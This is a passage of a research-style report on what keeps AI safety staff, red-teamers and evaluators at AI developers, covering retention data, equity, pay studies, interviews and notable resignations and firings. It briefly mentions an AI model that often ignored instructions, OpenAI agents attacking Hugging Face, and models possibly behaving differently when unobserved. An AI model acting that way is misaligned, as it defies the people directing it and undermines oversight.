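| Meta | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google | 1.17 | about 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both sources rank the companies in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic, 2.68 and 22, are too far apart for anyone to rely on either without knowing much more about whom each firm counted.

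These ratios also mix retention with growth. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 and hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22 to 1. One of 5,000 that loses 250 and hires 500 has a ratio of only 2 to 1, although its employees are half as likely to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and young for their retention to be assessed easily.

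Zeki's figures can be partly adjusted for growth. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Fast hiring therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's whole lead in retention.

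DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%.

Some of the evidence for an exodus is weaker than it sounds. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had left. The paper came out in 2021, so the group lost nearly half its members in five years. That is about 11% a year, close to the rate that SignalFire's 78% retention figure implies for DeepMind as a whole.

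### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to staff a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, with researchers from its rivals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, researchers with competing offers have been able to get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor notes, however, that stock options inflated many of Meta's figures.

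Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said on a podcast that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. By contrast, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more when some of its researchers considered joining Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, according to Nolan's 2025 article.

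Amodei's argument is about fairness, but matching offers fairly would also have been expensive. Suppose Meta offers $20 million to one of ten equally good researchers. Matching that offer would cost their employer $20 million, and giving all ten the same amount would cost $200 million. If the employer matched only the one offer, the other nine would have a reason to seek offers of their own.

Meta's money attracted people, but several of its prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. This fits the idea that people who join for money will also leave for it. However, these stories can't be used to calculate a retention rate, because recruits who stay at Meta don't make the news. Zeki's figures also suggest that Meta was still gaining researchers overall.

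A large stake in a company doesn't guarantee that people will stay either. By July 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded AI company, had left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly returned to OpenAI.

Meta wanted people who could build better models, so the episode is weak evidence about testers. But one pressure Axios describes might well affect testers too. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of their work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can while their skills are scarce. Even a tester who cares about safety might accept a large offer for that reason.

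### Does mission explain Anthropic's lead?

Mint argues that the most sought-after researchers have often put values ahead of money. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the risks of surveillance and autonomous weapons, after the company agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left OpenAI for Anthropic at about the same time. He praised Anthropic's values, talent and taste in research, but he also wanted to rejoin people he trusted and return to doing research himself, so it isn't clear that he would have moved for the values alone.

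SignalFire offers explanations for Anthropic's lead that have little to do with safety. It mentions autonomy, flexible working, open intellectual debate, careers that don't force people into management, and the popularity of the company's Claude models among programmers. Any of these could be right, but LinkedIn profiles don't record why people moved.

The case that mission drew people to Anthropic is stronger than the case that it kept them there. People who joined in the first two years had little reason to expect a fortune. Even in 2023, the company's sales were only about $41 million. Many of them probably came for the mission or the research. Two years later, however, they also owned shares that were becoming very valuable, and SignalFire measured their decision to stay.

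According to Weinberg, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vested. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91 when Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 19 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, said that very few employees had left and that they understood what they could give up by leaving.

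This makes it hard to interpret even a refusal of Meta's money. Suppose an Anthropic employee with $10 million of unvested shares turned down $50 million from Meta in August 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $170 billion. On money alone, that made sense only if they expected the shares to rise at least fivefold. By the time it went public, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, nearly nine times as much. Each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones, but the employee may still have come out ahead. They could have stayed because they were committed to the mission or because they expected their shares to become worth more than Meta's offer.

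DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic in SignalFire's figures, although it belongs to Google and could not offer shares in a young company about to go public. It reportedly discouraged departures by barring some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they left, while continuing to pay them. That is a long time to be away from a field that changes every few months. DeepMind also had a strong reputation for open-ended research, which gave people a reason to stay that was unrelated to safety.

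DeepMind then weakened that attraction by making some research harder to publish in 2025 and directing more of its staff towards Google's Gemini models. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Besley and Ghatak's model predicts this kind of departure when an employer changes its mission. But current and former staff also mentioned low morale, cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Since all of this happened over the same few years, the fall in DeepMind's ratio can't show how much each reason mattered.

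Anthropic could use its own records to better separate the effects of mission and equity, by comparing people it hired shortly before and shortly after a jump in its valuation. Suppose two engineers each receive $1 million in shares, one at $10 a share and the other a month later at $20. When the price reaches $83, the earlier recruit has $8.3 million and the later one $4.15 million. They joined nearly the same company with the same mission, so if earlier recruits are much less likely to quit after the same length of service, the shares are probably the reason. This works only if news of the higher valuation didn't immediately change who applied.

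Comparing the recruits of 2024 with those of 2026 would be less reliable, because the two groups may differ in their motives as well as their shares. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). These newer employees received their shares at much higher prices, so they have less to lose by leaving. Low turnover among them over the next two years would be better evidence that the mission retains staff, or at least that something other than past gains does.

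Anthropic's stock market listing provides another test. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. If money was keeping people at the company, departures should rise as they become free to sell the rest. But cash from a sale also lets people accept a lower salary elsewhere, so some may be leaving for the mission, to join an employer such as METR. Interpreting the number of departures would therefore require knowing where people went.

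### Measuring what people give up

Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to choose a technical approach. Retention figures can't show how much they value any of these. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern put a value on one of them by estimating how much pay scientists give up for freedom to do research.

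Comparing the salaries of different scientists is misleading, because employers that allow more freedom may also attract better scientists, who can command higher pay anywhere. Stern instead studied biologists finishing postdoctoral research, many of whom had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared the offers each person received, including those they turned down.

The offers in this invented example show why that helps:

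| | Offers with freedom to publish | Offers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $500,000 and $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Weaker scientist | $300,000 | $350,000 and $350,000 |
| Average of all offers | $433,000 | $417,000 |

Each scientist would have to give up $50,000 in pay to take an offer with freedom. The offers with freedom still pay about $17,000 more on average, because the stronger scientist received more of them.

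In a simple version of Stern's method, the pay in an offer is:

pay = a + bF + e

Here, a is what the market pays for this scientist's ability, F is how much freedom the job allows, b is the effect of freedom on pay, and e covers everything else. Subtracting one of a scientist's offers from another removes a, because it is the same in both. Researchers can then estimate b without measuring ability. In the example, F is 1 for a job with freedom and 0 for a job without it, so b is −$50,000.

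Stern found that employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered them less pay, even when he left out academic jobs. The result appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

The estimate is a market price, and a particular scientist may value freedom much more or less. If two jobs are otherwise the same, someone who gives up $50,000 for the one with more freedom values that freedom at $50,000 or more. Freedom may also make scientists more productive, for example by keeping them in touch with discoveries elsewhere, and an employer may share that gain with them through higher pay. The estimate would then understate how much scientists like the freedom itself.

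A similar study of safety staff would need people who had received offers at about the same time from employers with different missions. Ideally, it would include evaluators choosing between METR, Anthropic and a company that does no safety work. The researchers would have to record rejected offers as well as accepted ones. They should also ask candidates to rate each employer's commitment to safety before choosing, since people may think better of an employer after joining it.

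Equity would be the hardest part to measure. Researchers would have to value shares at their price on the day of the offer and ask candidates how much they expected the price to rise. Using later prices would make it seem that people who joined Anthropic in 2024 had accepted a very large sum to work on safety. If shares were ignored, the same people might seem to have given up nothing, because Anthropic's salaries are about as high as its rivals'.

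The researchers would also need to measure research freedom, computing power, access to unreleased models and location separately from mission. An outside evaluator may offer more independence than a developer but much less computing power, so comparing only two employers could not separate the effects of these features. The study should also record both first and final offers, because Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers but a rival may raise its own after hearing Anthropic's.

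A study would need a manageable number of people, about 90, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average sacrifice of $30,000 at the 5% significance level, if the gap between two offers to the same person typically varies by about $100,000 for other reasons. Separating the effects of several features would take more people. Even a large study would leave out anyone who applied to only one employer. This group could include the most committed people, who may refuse to apply to a company they distrust.

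A study of offers would also not show whether the people who gave up the most pay turned out to be the best testers. Researchers would have to follow them into their jobs and compare, for example, how many planted faults each person caught two years later.

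## Surveys and interviews with red-teamers, evaluators and job-seekers

People who attacked chatbots in 2022 told interviewers that they did it mostly for fun and out of curiosity, usually in their own time. Crowdworkers who handle harmful content for an hourly wage want higher pay, and computer science students rank pay first among what they look for in a job. The answers differ partly because these groups faced different choices. Few people in these studies were salaried testers at a leading AI developer, so the studies are more useful for learning what might wear testers out than for deciding whether mission or pay keeps them.

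### Why people attacked chatbots for free

Just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were getting language models to misbehave for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). They started with those who posted most about it online, then asked each person to suggest others. The group included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The video calls lasted almost an hour on average, and many participants demonstrated an attack.

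Most of them enjoyed the activity for its own sake. One described wondering whether a model could do something, starting to experiment and getting "trapped for an hour or two". Many were also worried about harm. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control.

Inie and colleagues count this worry, like fun, as intrinsic motivation, but it is closer to mission motivation. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless might attack its models for free but refuse to work there.

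Unpaid attackers could still gain something. One admitted to wanting "somebody to hire me to do this", and many mentioned social credit or attention online. One participant's post reached about 100,000 people. Because Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their attacks publicly, they probably found more who liked attention and fewer who kept their discoveries for paying clients. They also studied the hobby when almost anyone could break a new chatbot in plain English. Gray Swan's trouble finding capable competitors suggests that fewer people enjoy it now that it takes technical skill.

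Academics who study red-teaming gave other reasons. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of attack prompts, 15 of them doctoral students. Some became interested after seeing users share jailbreaks on Reddit. Others wanted to apply methods they already knew, help companies meet the European Union's AI Act or repair the faults that red-teamers find. One had entered a competition and then turned it into a larger research project.

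One interviewee with a background in machine learning didn't much like rewriting prompts, because this "does not contribute much in terms of technology". That could be a problem for an employer that wants testers to do careful, repetitive work. A researcher may believe in the mission, earn a high salary and still get bored with tasks that others in their field don't respect. Letting such people build testing tools for part of the week might keep them longer than a raise would.

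Only 3 of the 16 people in industry whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited agreed to talk, compared with 19 of the 60 they invited from outside it. Companies often keep their red-teaming confidential, so industry red-teamers may be the least free to discuss their motives, even though theirs matter most to developers.

### Repeated exposure to harmful content

To test whether a model will help a violent racist, a red-teamer may have to write like one. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this makes red-teaming different from moderating social media, where people review what others have posted. Red-teamers imagine a harm, try to get the model to produce it, write a report and start again.

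Red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and other researchers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. If that is common, a company's best red-teamers may have the strongest reason to stop. A survey of 188 content moderators found moderate to severe distress in about 93% of them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. These signs were weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text.

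This evidence doesn't show how many red-teamers suffer, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that those in Anthropic's early study felt positive about their tasks. The risk probably depends more on the subject and the hours than on the job title. A red-teamer who hunts for payment fraud may see no graphic images, while a moderator may see thousands a day.

Pendse and colleagues looked for useful supports in four other jobs:

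| Job | Strain it shares with red-teaming | Support that red-teamers could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Playing cruel or violent characters | Leave the role behind after each session, for example by using a separate computer account for attacks, and talk about it with colleagues |
| Therapist | Feeling that the work never ends | Rotate between different kinds of case |
| Conflict photographer | Recording disturbing events | Limit exposure, and watch for personal warning signs such as heavier drinking |
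| Content moderator | Seeing harmful material again and again | Keep an emotional distance at work without becoming numb outside it |

Confidentiality makes some of this harder, because red-teamers usually can't describe their attacks to outsiders. Pendse and colleagues think red-teamers may still be free to discuss how the work made them feel, perhaps in a group with members from several companies. They also suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which could negotiate recovery time and help contractors get health insurance.

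Pendse and colleagues also recommend that employers teach red-teamers to see the job as "bearing witness" to harms that AI could do to vulnerable people. Employers would then be using the mission to help people endure the work as well as to recruit them. This might help, but it costs almost nothing, so a company could be tempted to offer it in place of shorter sessions. Pendse and colleagues didn't test any of these supports on red-teamers. A developer could test rotation fairly easily by introducing it team by team in random order and comparing sleep, sick leave and resignations.

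### Red-teamers with little standing

Red-teamers may also tire of colleagues who don't want their findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, found through social networks and referrals. The interviewees were in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers who did the work alongside another job, a product manager and academics. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

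Companies usually brought in red-teamers after they had built the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One outsourced red-teamer recalled that by the fifth day of testing, the boss was hinting that they should let the defending team win. Another worked on a weather-forecasting system, where the team created false disaster warnings. The managers at first liked these so much that they considered using them for publicity. But when the team showed that it could get into the system and pause its sensors, the managers were furious and ordered it to stop.

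Red-teamers were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant firm on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least".

Even a strong commitment to safety may soon fade where testers expect managers to suppress serious findings. They have less reason to spend another week looking for one. Higher pay might keep them in the job without making their search more careful.

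Low standing may also make people leave, but Ren and colleagues didn't measure departures. The clearest account of people leaving concerns harmful content. The same e-commerce engineer, one of the two women, said that mostly men tested models for pornography when she joined. A senior colleague who had already resigned told her that the images had affected his sex life, and a manager worried about the men's health. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left the team. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gave them the testing until women were doing all of it.

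Most of this story comes from one person, so it may not be typical, even in China. But it shows how a company could keep turnover low while harming its staff, by giving the most unpleasant tasks to the people least likely to resign. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said that staff had to look after their own mental health.

An employer could investigate whether low standing makes testers leave by recording what managers did with each tester's serious findings. If testers whose findings led to no action left sooner than equally paid colleagues who did similar work, low standing would be a likely cause. The employer would also need to count requests to move to another team, because testers can leave the job without leaving the company.

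### Fair pay and the freedom to stop

Crowdworkers have even less protection, and they have clear views about pay. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held individual sessions of about an hour with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who design tasks for them and 3 employees of crowdsourcing platforms. Participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The tasks included labelling and moderating harmful content as well as red-teaming. Participants described their experiences, then commented on mock-ups of warnings and filters.

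One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. One task designer proposed that platforms charge 2% to 5% more for disturbing tasks. Even if the worker received the full surcharge, $12.50 would rise to at most $13.13.

Some task designers worried that much higher pay would push people into tasks that could hurt them. One thought that sensitive people would accept such tasks "without even looking back". The people who raised this objection would have had to find the extra money, and the workers asked for higher pay. The worry still has some basis, since one worker said that many others ignored the sensitivity of a task and just wanted to collect the money. But low pay doesn't protect someone who needs the income. To earn $100, that person must spend eight hours on disturbing content at $12.50 an hour, but only two and a half at $40.

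The way an employer pays may matter as much as the amount. One worker found parts of a task too distressing but felt there was "no option" except to finish. Several workers wanted to be paid for the work they had done before stopping. At least one task designer agreed, because the unfinished work would still be useful.

In a hypothetical hour-long task that becomes upsetting after 40 minutes, a worker who is paid $12.50 only on completion loses all of it by stopping at that point. A worker paid $30 an hour for time worked gives up only $10, although the rate is more than twice as high. Partial payment can therefore do more than low pay to reduce the pressure to finish.

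It doesn't reduce the pressure to start a task, so workers wanted clear warnings beforehand. Some task designers feared that warnings would scare people away. An executive at one platform suggested letting workers choose between a harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. Workers could then avoid the harm without losing income, but they would have to work longer, and the platform would need enough harmless work.

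Warnings also depend on people knowing their own limits. One worker did not realise that they never wanted to see injuries until they saw a violent fight during a task. Another said they had become used to the material, which could mean they were coping well or no longer noticed the strain.

Salaried red-teamers don't lose wages when they close a disturbing transcript, so pressure to keep going is more likely to come from concern about a manager's opinion. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that employees can always refuse a request. For salaried staff, the equivalent of partial payment would be a right to hand over a task without any effect on promotion. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that labour protections are harder to enforce when companies outsource this work to vendors with workers around the world, so a developer's promises to its own staff may not cover everyone who tests its models.

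### What computer science students look for

Developers recruit many of their engineers from computer science, where most people don't choose a job for ethical reasons. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. About 70% were in their fourth year or had recently graduated. Respondents ranked six considerations and could add one of their own.

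| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Abdalla and colleagues then compared people's concerns with their applications. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If someone objected to military work, for example, but had applied to a company with military contracts, the researchers told them about those contracts and asked whether this changed anything. Only 55% of people with such conflicts said they were now less likely to apply.

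Many applicants said they needed a job, and one said they would work for "Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Among those who stood by their applications, about a fifth said salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. A similar number said nobody could avoid companies like these, or gave some other moral justification. Several thought their specific role mattered, so they might accept a job at a company with military contracts if their team didn't build weapons.

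A mission may still help recruit testers despite these results, because an average can hide a committed minority. If 10% of students ranked ethics first and the rest put it at about 5.5, the average would still be 5.01. An employer that needs 30 testers can hire from the 10%. The students were also considering whether to avoid a harmful company, and someone who wouldn't turn down Amazon on principle might still find safety work attractive. When Hedblom and colleagues tested real job advertisements, those with a social purpose drew many more applicants.

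A ranking also can't show how much pay a person would give up. Someone who needs $60,000 to live on might rank pay first but still choose a $300,000 offer over a $320,000 one because the work seems more useful. Experienced engineers are more likely than students to get offers like these.

The respondents were volunteers, and there were too few to represent all computer science students. They also thought they cared more than their peers did. About 22% felt strong concern about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought strong concern was typical of their field. The students may have exaggerated their own concern, or they may underestimate their peers' concern, in which case employers may too.

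### Where trained safety researchers go

People who have already chosen AI safety mostly report staying in it. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, including some at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. According to its recruitment post, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and fellows get $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. The stipend is $1,250 a week, about a third of what Anthropic's fellowship pays, although free housing in Berkeley or London narrows the gap.

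An earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (Richards, 2024), had a similar result. It covered 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI safety or control, and another 29% did such research independently. Only one person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

The true share of alumni still in safety research could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had left, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. Alumni who moved to a trading firm probably had less interest in answering, so the true share is likely below the reported 78%, though how far below is unknown.

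The categories are also hard to separate, because a person can join a company for its safety mission and end up making its models more powerful. Three alumni eventually described their work as improving AI capabilities, two of them after Richards had calculated the percentages. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of those two also did safety research.

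In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS asked how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answers were better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. These answers help explain how people get safety jobs, but not why they choose one employer over another.

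Even a perfect count of alumni in safety jobs couldn't separate mission from pay, because employers such as Anthropic offer both.

Money may matter more to people who have a good salary to lose. In a 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety, those working in industry were more concerned about funding than academics were, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. At the time, AI developers were hiring far fewer safety staff than they do today.

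### Why stated motives are weak evidence

People tend to explain a choice by whatever differed between their options. An unpaid volunteer who spends an evening attacking a chatbot can't cite pay as the reason. A crowdworker compares paid tasks, so they might cite it. A red-team engineer at Anthropic, who could earn about the same building its products, might honestly say they chose testing for the mission, even though they gave up no pay to do it.

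Many people also prefer to give a noble reason for wanting a job. Safety employers reward them for it, since Anthropic asks applicants why they want to work there and MATS asks about their motivation. Someone who has refined that answer over several applications may repeat it to a researcher and believe it.

People can judge others' motives more harshly than their own. The crowdworker who told Qian and colleagues that others only wanted the money also said they would stop a harmful task themselves, even if they lost their pay. Yet the same worker described a task so stressful that they "just" wanted to finish it. The worker may have been sincere both times, but a researcher who recorded only the stated willingness to stop would have a poor idea of how this person behaves under pressure.

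Most of these studies also miss people who have quit. Suppose a company hires 100 testers, half of them mainly for the mission and half mainly for the pay. The company then changes direction, and 30 of the mission-driven testers leave, along with 10 of the others. A survey of the remaining 60 would find that only a third care mainly about the mission. Managers might conclude that the mission matters little to their testers, even though disappointment with it caused most of the departures.

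## Why safety staff have resigned or been dismissed

Safety staff who publicly explain why they left a developer rarely mention pay. They more often complain that the company is moving too fast or has put products ahead of safety. Some risked or gave up valuable shares when they left, which makes their explanations more believable.

### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing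 power, but the team reportedly never received it. A higher salary would not have made up for this, because safety researchers can't run large experiments without computing power.

Leike soon joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman, who also joined Anthropic.

The day after Leike's departure, news broke that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing their vested equity. OpenAI had used these agreements since at least 2019 and dropped the requirement after it became public.

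Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he went on to start a non-profit that warns about the risks. He risked losing his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* puts that equity at $2 million. It made up about 85% of his family's wealth, which on these figures left about $350,000 in other assets.

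The agreements also make earlier departures hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 over safety and signed one could not have criticised the company afterwards, so their silence doesn't show that they left satisfied.

### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he warned "the world is in peril" and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, but didn't say specifically why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he planned to study poetry. He was therefore not leaving for a better-paid job, although people with valuable shares can more easily afford to give up a salary.

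In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because the company had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the company would abandon these promises once it depended on the revenue. A company that thinks of its mission only as preventing catastrophe might not expect to lose people over advertising.

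OpenAI also ended its Mission Alignment team in 2026. A company can change its priorities like this without anyone resigning, and if the team's members take other jobs at the company, its retention figures will not show the change.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention, although he had hardly worked in safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and moved to safety research a week before he quit. He had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety. In his resignation post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes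 that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there must stay for six before any of their shares vest. A recruit granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would own $500,000 of them at six months. Coxon's own grant isn't public, but his decision to leave is much better evidence of conviction than an interview answer. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear, but they also gave him a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI, and he criticised it anyway.

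Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every developer to invest too little in safety, and doesn't single out Anthropic. METR has no shares to offer, and Anthropic went public less than three months after Benton left. Benton presumably kept any shares that had already vested. Even so, leaving for METR is stronger evidence of mission motivation than moving to another developer would be.

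David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the end of September. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Explaining his resignation in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI habitually released systems and strengthened the safeguards when problems emerged, which he considered too risky for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted better scientific evidence that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

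OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the company had just cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, a model that it considered unreliable and that often ignored instructions. This gives the reply some support, but a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted.

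OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left before Robinson. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions the departure as part of the upheaval in the company's safety division but gives no reason for it. The timing alone is not enough to count Heidecke among the protesters, because people also leave jobs when they are tired or have a better offer.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI.

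The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September the news site The Information had described a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected three of its researchers of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source, and METR has since hired him.

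OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the details. The three deny sharing any secrets and say they never received a written explanation.

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
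- Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The proposal asked developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

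All three people OpenAI dismissed were outspoken about safety, but an honest search for a leak could have led to the same three people. OpenAI was looking for people in contact with an outside safety researcher, and outspoken safety staff are far more likely than others to have such contacts. The pattern may look suspicious because, if 10% of employees were outspoken, the chance of picking three outspoken people at random would be one in 1,000, but OpenAI's search was not random.

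OpenAI's history makes some observers more suspicious. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claimed that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board, and thezvi finds this claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

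The dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and thezvi notes that current employees have not commented publicly. But his claim is plausible, because people who don't know which action got a colleague dismissed are likely to avoid more than the rules forbid. An evaluator might, for example, stop asking METR for advice even on matters they are free to discuss.

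The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR in November.

### Who is missing from these accounts

Few people who quit write essays about it, and those who do are unusual. SignalFire's figures suggest that OpenAI loses about 18% of its staff a year. If it had 200 safety staff and they left at that rate, 36 would leave in a year. Even if four of them explained their reasons publicly, outsiders would not know why the other 32 had left or why 164 had stayed. Some of the 32 may have taken better-paid jobs, and others may have shared Robinson's complaints but not wanted a public argument. People who are happy in their jobs have little reason to write about it, and reporters have little reason to interview them.

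Most of the people in the best-known cases were not testers. Coxon spent almost his whole career building models, and Hitzig objected to advertising. Robinson and Korbak were closer to being evaluators or red-teamers, since one wrote safety reports and the other worked with outside evaluators.

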